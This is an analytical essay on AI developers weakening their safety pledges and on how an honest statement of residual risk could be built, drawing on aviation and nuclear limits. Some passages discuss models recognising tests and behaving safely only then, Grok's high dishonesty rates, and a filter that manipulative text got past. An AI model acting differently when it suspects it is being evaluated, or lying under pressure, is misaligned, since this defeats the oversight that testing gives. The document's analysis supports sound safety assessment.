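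Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven had published a framework. Four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", according to the Index. The fifth, xAI, had a weaker framework to begin with. It did not establish who decides whether to release a model, and it allowed for the benefits of a release to outweigh the risks a benchmark identified.

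The institute has its own position on AI risk. Its chair, Max Tegmark, co-wrote the 2023 proposal for provably safe AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. This matters most for the grades, which depend on judgment. Anyone can check a claim about a changed pledge against the old and new texts. Those texts clearly support the claim about Anthropic. They support the claim about OpenAI less fully, because OpenAI's 2025 framework added a clause about competitors but, like the 2023 version, still restricted further development of a Critical model. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the Index's main findings report the retreat without quoting the old and new wording.

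The Index also relies mostly on public documents and assumes that companies' official reports are true. It can show that the wording of a pledge changed, but not whether the company would have kept the original.

Some frameworks improved while the pledges to pause weakened. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and misalignment, and Anthropic's provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

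### Honest correction or free promises

A company that finds it can't keep a promise should say so. If it leaves the false promise in place, it misleads people who may rely on it, for instance when they decide whether a law is necessary. The roboticists and Mobileye's researchers are the best examples of honest correction, because they replaced an impossible promise with the strongest one they could prove. Anthropic's defenders see the 2026 rewrite in a similar way, and it did lead to more detailed reports about risk.

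Critics worry about what other companies will learn from Anthropic dropping its pledge. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted 19 months earlier, in July 2024, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Model Republic's summary, they reasoned that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

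A simple model shows when this worry is justified. Let B be what a company gains by making a promise, such as public trust or lighter regulation. Let p be the chance that the promise is ever put to the test, C the cost of keeping it then, and L the cost of withdrawing it. A company that will choose the cheaper option expects to pay p × min(C, L), so it gains from promising if

B > p × min(C, L)

Suppose a promise to pause is worth $50 million to a company (B), the chance that it will require a pause is 50% (p), and a pause would cost the company $5 billion. If withdrawing the promise costs only $20 million, the expected cost of promising is $10 million, so the company makes the promise and withdraws it if a pause is required. If withdrawing costs $2 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion and the company makes no promise. Another company, for which a pause would cost $80 million, would still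 make the promise in that case, and would keep it. The public can therefore learn something from a promise only if withdrawing it is expensive.

So far, companies seem to have faced little penalty for withdrawing a promise. Anthropic's overall grade in the Index was C+ both before and after it dropped the pledge, and it still ranked first. This is weak evidence, because the grade averages six areas and the experts did criticise the rewrite. Heavier penalties would also have a drawback, because if critics punished every correction equally, companies would hide their mistakes or promise nothing. The penalty should be heaviest for a company that made a promise it already doubted.

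Internal documents from the time of the promise would be the best evidence of whether a company doubted it could keep its word. If it believed it could and later learned otherwise, it made an honest mistake. Anthropic's account is mixed, because the company says it expected difficulties from the start but hoped that other companies and governments would help solve them.

The timing of a change also helps show whether a company is honest or opportunistic, since an honest company should correct a promise when it discovers the problem rather than wait until keeping the promise is about to become a burden. Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite a year before Anthropic adopted it, which suggests that the problem was known well before the deadline but that the company was slow to tell the public.

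The direction of changes across many companies would also be useful evidence. If companies were as likely to promise too little as too much, the chance that all four pledges to pause would weaken is only one in 16. But the companies influence one another, and a careful company might start with a strict rule and relax it as it learns. A better test would be whether companies ever tighten a rule when doing so is expensive.

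The companies' next promises may be the most useful evidence of what they have learned. The Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have expressed support for a pause if other developers join in, without settling what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 all four companies the Index had criticised, along with Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. If the companies have learned to promise only what they can do, the audits should take place and the companies should accept unwelcome results. But some of them will redefine or drop the audits once an auditor objects to a profitable release if they have learned that they can make promises without consequences.

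## What an honest statement of residual risk would contain

A company that withdraws an absolute promise still has to tell people how much risk remains. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have published figures for tolerable risk for decades, and AI developers could learn from how some of those limits have failed.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The limit applies separately to each type of failure. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 such potential failures, which together would cause one disaster in ten million flight hours. The limit covers faults in the aircraft's systems, but not storms, sabotage or most pilot errors.

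Engineers calculate the rate from the design, as they do for the safety electronics in factory robots. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. Engineers don't assign a failure rate to software. Instead, its developers follow a process that is stricter when a failure would have worse consequences.

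The limit protects passengers only if the manufacturer recognises which failures are catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a fault in a single sensor could make software push the nose down. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct this, so it put the failure in a less severe class, with a limit about 10,000 times looser. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the American regulator estimated that the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

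The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its 1986 safety goals relative to other risks people face. For people living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Koessler and colleagues give this distance as 50 miles, which comes from a 1983 version of the goals. The NRC put Americans' yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a yearly risk of about 5 in 10 million.

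Analysts argue that a plant meets the goals by listing the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and estimating how likely each safety system is to fail afterwards. As a simpler test, the NRC uses a limit of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every century for 100 reactors. The NRC uses the goals to judge whether it needs new general requirements, not as conditions of a plant's licence.

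In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC later put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, or 60 times its limit. Nobody knew about the hole while the reactor was running, so earlier calculations left it out. The goals also cover only deaths. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed nobody quickly, so a similar accident in the United States would barely count against the first goal.

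For nuclear plants, Britain treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may stop only when the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

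Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each faces a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. Over 25 years, that means 0.5 expected deaths. If assessors value preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £1 million. The operator would probably have to pay for a £2 million measure but could refuse a £50 million one. The principle sets no exact cutoff between them, and critics find it vague.

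The Royal Air Force also used this principle. In 2006 one of its Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

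Regulators also disagree about how much risk is tolerable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. The right limit can't be calculated, so somebody has to choose one, and the people at risk should be able to find out who chose it.

### Nine parts of a statement about AI

The nine parts proposed here draw on the limits above, the ways those limits failed, and several proposals for AI, none of which contains the whole list.

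**The harm and its severity.** The statement should name the harm and say what it leaves out, so that nobody mistakes a limit on deaths for a limit on all damage. *Acceptable Misalignment*, by van Lier and colleagues, says assessors should consider how long a harm lasts, whether it can be reversed, and whether small harms could add up to a serious one. The statement should also specify which hazards each limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, which the regulator replaced with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. If a developer may split one hazard into ten and apply the same limit to each, the total permitted risk can be ten times as large.

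A statement of residual risk should give its unit of exposure, such as flight hours in aviation or reactor-years in nuclear power. An AI developer could use tasks, users or years, but it should also publish the expected total, because ten times as much use means ten times as much harm if the rate per task stays constant. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI, but point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside it.

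An honest statement of residual risk would give a probability range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in damage a year". If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, they know to look for a mistake. They learn much less from a prediction of a "significant" rise, or from a risk report that rates a danger as "low". A range also shows how uncertain the developer is, which a single figure would hide.

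An honest statement of residual risk would list the assumptions behind each guarantee. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, describe how they did this when assessing a self-steering ferry for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. For example, the ferry's planning software guarantees a safe course if it receives data on every obstacle, which the sensing software must in turn guarantee. Assessors then look for ways a guarantee could fail even if its assumptions are true, and ways an assumption could turn out false. Looking for false assumptions might have exposed Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

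**Who bears the risk.** Van Lier and colleagues argue that a small risk can still be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. They ask who has the power to accept the risk and who can get protection or redress. People may put up with a technology only because they lack information or have no alternative, so their use of it does not prove that its risks are justified.

**The evidence and its gaps.** Readers need to know what the developer tested, what the tests would have missed and what information it has withheld. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing non-public examples. A company can disclose that such examples exist, and whether they would raise or lower readers' confidence, without publishing the details.

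An honest statement would say what the risk is compared with. Many AI developers report marginal risk, the risk their model adds, but measure it from different baselines, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes competitors' models, each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Small increases also add up, so ten companies that each add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year together add about 1 in 100. Koessler and colleagues also want increases stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

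The statement should say **what the developer will do if the limit is passed**. The developer should commit to this before it sees the results, when it has less reason to argue that a particular result is acceptable. Passing the limit could trigger a halt, further tests, or a duty to notify a regulator who can veto the release.

**The statement should say who may change the limit, and how.** Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because the public bears much of the risk. The limit must be able to change because circumstances can change. Van Lier and colleagues mention playground equipment that has begun to burn children as summers get hotter, although nobody altered it. But people should see the old wording, the new wording and the reasons before a change takes effect.

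### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that handles office work, such as answering email and sending files. The company worries most about leaks, in which the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person. In 10,000 test tasks, the agent leaks nothing, and the company wants to announce that "our model is safe".

By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 leaks in 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. The company expects 10 million tasks a day:

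10,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 3,000 leaks a day

The agent may be far better than this, but the tests do not show it.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. Suppose instead that it recognises a share s of the tests and never leaks anything in those. Only the remaining tests provide evidence about normal use, so the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (10,000 × (1 − s))

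| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Upper bound per task | Possible leaks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| All | 0 | None | Up to 10 million |

The company will not know s exactly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that in 9% of cases across its alignment audits, the model's output expressed a suspicion that it was being tested. If s were 9%, the bound would rise only to about 3,300 leaks a day. But xAI notes that a model may also recognise a test without expressing this in its output, so 9% is more like a minimum.

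Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. A small release could help, because the agent would be doing real tasks rather than tests it might recognise. If it handled 10,000 tasks a day for 30 days and auditors checked every one and found no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate would fall to 1 in 100,000. At full scale, that still allows 100 leaks a day. The trial could also cause up to 90 leaks if the true rate is at the first upper bound, so the people whose files are at risk should hear about it beforehand.

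Here is how the company could rewrite "our model is safe" before the trial. All the details are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Harm and severity | The agent may send a confidential file to the wrong person. Some files contain medical or financial records, and we cannot reverse a leak |
| Unit of exposure | We count leaks per task and per day, and expect 10 million tasks a day at full release |
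| Probability range | Between 0 and 3 leaks per 10,000 tasks, at 95% confidence. At full release, that could mean 3,000 a day |
| Assumptions | Our test tasks resemble real ones, our checkers noticed every leak, and the agent behaves the same when it does not suspect a test. If it recognised nine tests in ten, there could be 30,000 leaks a day |
| Who bears the risk | Mainly the people named in the files, who did not choose to use the agent. We will inform and compensate them |
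| Evidence and gaps | 10,000 tests in English, with no leaks. We have not tested the agent against people who try to trick it |
| Comparison | Office staff leak about 3 files per 100,000 similar tasks. We cannot yet show that the agent does better |
| Limit and action | Our limit is 1 leak per 100,000 tasks. We will start with 300,000 audited tasks over 30 days and stop if there are more than three leaks. We will not expand until the upper bound is within the limit |
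| Changes | An outside auditor counts the leaks. Only the regulator may raise the limit, after publishing its reasons |

This statement would not help sell the agent, but a hospital could use it to decide against sending patient files through the agent, and an auditor could find out within a month whether the company had kept its commitments. If one leak occurred during the trial, the company would need about 474,000 tasks, rather than 300,000, to support its limit at the same confidence.

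Leaks happen often enough that they can be counted. A statement about an AI-assisted biological attack would need the same nine parts, but its probability range would have to come mostly from expert judgment.

### Proposals for using risk limits

Risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide releases on their own, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. For instance, a company might decide that a model may raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by at most 1 in 100,000. Experts would estimate how much laboratory help a model could give before the risk passed that limit. The company would then test for that level of help, which is much easier to measure than the chance of an attack.

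Most companies have capability thresholds but no published risk limit behind them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that these thresholds are largely qualitative. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon identifies the right danger, but two evaluators could apply it differently to the same model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes expected harm as a common unit for misuse. For each type of attack, analysts would estimate the harm without AI and the additional harm with it, then link the additional harm to the model's test scores and release conditions. Regulators could then compare a model open to everyone with a more capable one that only vetted customers can use. The proposal treats automated AI research separately because its danger does not start with a human attacker.

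### xAI's two numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August of that year, set two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to be below 1 in 2. MASK consists of 1,000 questions that put a model under pressure to lie. Testers find out separately what the model believes, and count a lie when its answer contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

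The numbers are easy to check, but neither is a limit on harm. If a model answers restricted questions 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). The limit on restricted answers does not specify how dangerous that answer may be or how many people may ask. The limit on dishonesty is even less directly related to harm, and a model that lies in 49% of these situations meets it.

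Grok 4.1 had almost exactly that score. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49% for one version and 46% for another, up from 43% for Grok 4. With 1,000 questions, the 49% figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate on similar questions could have been above the limit.

The same document reports that a filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, or 20% when the user added text designed to manipulate it. The first figure is below xAI's limit of 1 in 20 and the second is four times that limit, but xAI had not specified whether the limit covered such attacks. The model itself may also refuse questions that the filter misses.

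*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the thresholds near-meaningless and objects to how xAI applied them. When the company released a coding model, it played down the MASK results because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant, although the framework contained no such exception.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept both limits in December. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), contains neither. It requires xAI to find the risks "acceptable" before a release, with a safety margin, and leaves the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence. If a new Grok model answered a tenth of the restricted questions, it would have broken the old rule, but xAI could release it under the new one. The new rule is therefore weaker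 in this respect. California's SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes, and removing the only two numerical limits on release looks like one.

The honesty limit was not close to blocking a release, since Grok 4.20 had scored 27% on a modified version of MASK in April. The new framework also promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which would measure risk better than the old test scores, but it sets no upper limit for those estimates.

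### Attempts to calculate the harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to calculate harm directly for nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the harm rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. A developer that measured only the chance of success would miss most of this increase.

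The researchers took the figures for attacks without AI from past cases and intelligence on cyber threats. For one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts then estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder problems in two hacking benchmarks. Each expert gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their differences and estimated again. The researchers drew thousands of samples from the experts' ranges to get a range for the total harm.

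In the models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and one expert gave a figure that was a third of the figure without AI. To save time, the researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower, so it may have underestimated the total harm in the other scenarios.

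Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated, since the best models now solve much harder hacking problems than the best models did in 2025. Their approach is still useful because two experts can use it to find which factor they disagree about. Someone who doubts that AI will attract new attackers, for example, can adjust that figure and see how much the total changes.

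### False precision

One objection is that numerical estimates of AI risk are falsely precise. An estimate of 0.3% looks like a measurement even if it started as a guess. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could exploit the uncertainty to produce the result it wants, with a "veneer of plausibility".

A vague description of risk is no more accurate than a numerical estimate, and it makes the guess behind it harder to see. A developer that publishes a wide range, with the reasons for it, shows how little it knows and lets outsiders dispute each step of its reasoning. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each step of an attack without estimating the total risk, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the result.

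This works well for comparing safeguards and finding disagreements, but less well for deciding whether to release a model. If experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people between one in a million and one in 100, the expected deaths range from 1 to 10,000 a year. A limit of 100 would fall inside that range, so the developer could not tell whether the risk exceeded the limit. The estimates would make the choice explicit, but the developer would still have to decide whether to go by the top of the range and hold the model back, or go by the middle and release it.

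### Attackers who adapt

An aircraft part may fail at a fairly steady rate, but a safeguard against attackers may not. It might stop all 10,000 attacks in a test and then fail almost every time once somebody publishes a new trick. New AI models also differ from old ones, so the performance of past models is a poor guide to the failure rate of new ones.

A developer can partly address this by attaching a date and conditions to its estimate. It could state how many hours experts needed to break the safeguards, how quickly it can block a newly published trick, and how many people might use the trick before then. If 2,000 malicious users try it each day and a fix takes three days, up to 6,000 could get through. The estimate would lapse when the model changes or somebody finds a better attack. The developer could also use near misses as evidence instead of waiting for a disaster.

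This reply is weakest for the worst harms. Murray and colleagues note in their paper on method that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. But by the rule of three, ten years without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 attacks a year, and most of those years came before AI could help much. Experts must fill the gap with judgment, and they cannot estimate the chance of an attack that none of them has imagined. An honest range may therefore have to be so wide that it supports only caution.

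The history of steam power also suggests that a limit is of little use until someone understands the danger. McGeorge and Glomsrud report 233 steamboat explosions, with 2,562 deaths, between 1816 and 1848. Lawmakers made owners and captains responsible, but accident rates stayed high because neither knew how to prevent the explosions. The rates fell once engineers understood why boilers burst and regulators enforced standards based on that knowledge.

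### Permission to cause harm

A published limit can also look like permission to cause harm up to it. In the invented example, the agent could expose 100 people's files every day and stay within a limit of 1 leak per 100,000 tasks. The company could call this compliance, although those people never agreed to it.

Koessler and colleagues answer that every release already involves accepting some risk. Without a published limit, the company decides privately how much to accept, and the same 100 people may have their files exposed without anyone having to defend that decision. A limit need not be a target. Under the British approach, a company below the upper limit must still make every improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Lawmakers can also keep the company liable for each leak, even if the company stays within the limit.

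The British approach requires a regulator who can find out what an improvement would cost and is willing to demand that the company make it. Few AI regulators could do that today. Left to itself, a company has little reason to spend money reducing a risk that its own rules already allow. Grok's dishonesty rate rose from 43% to 49% between two versions, but xAI's rules did not require it to explain the increase because both rates were below its 50% limit.
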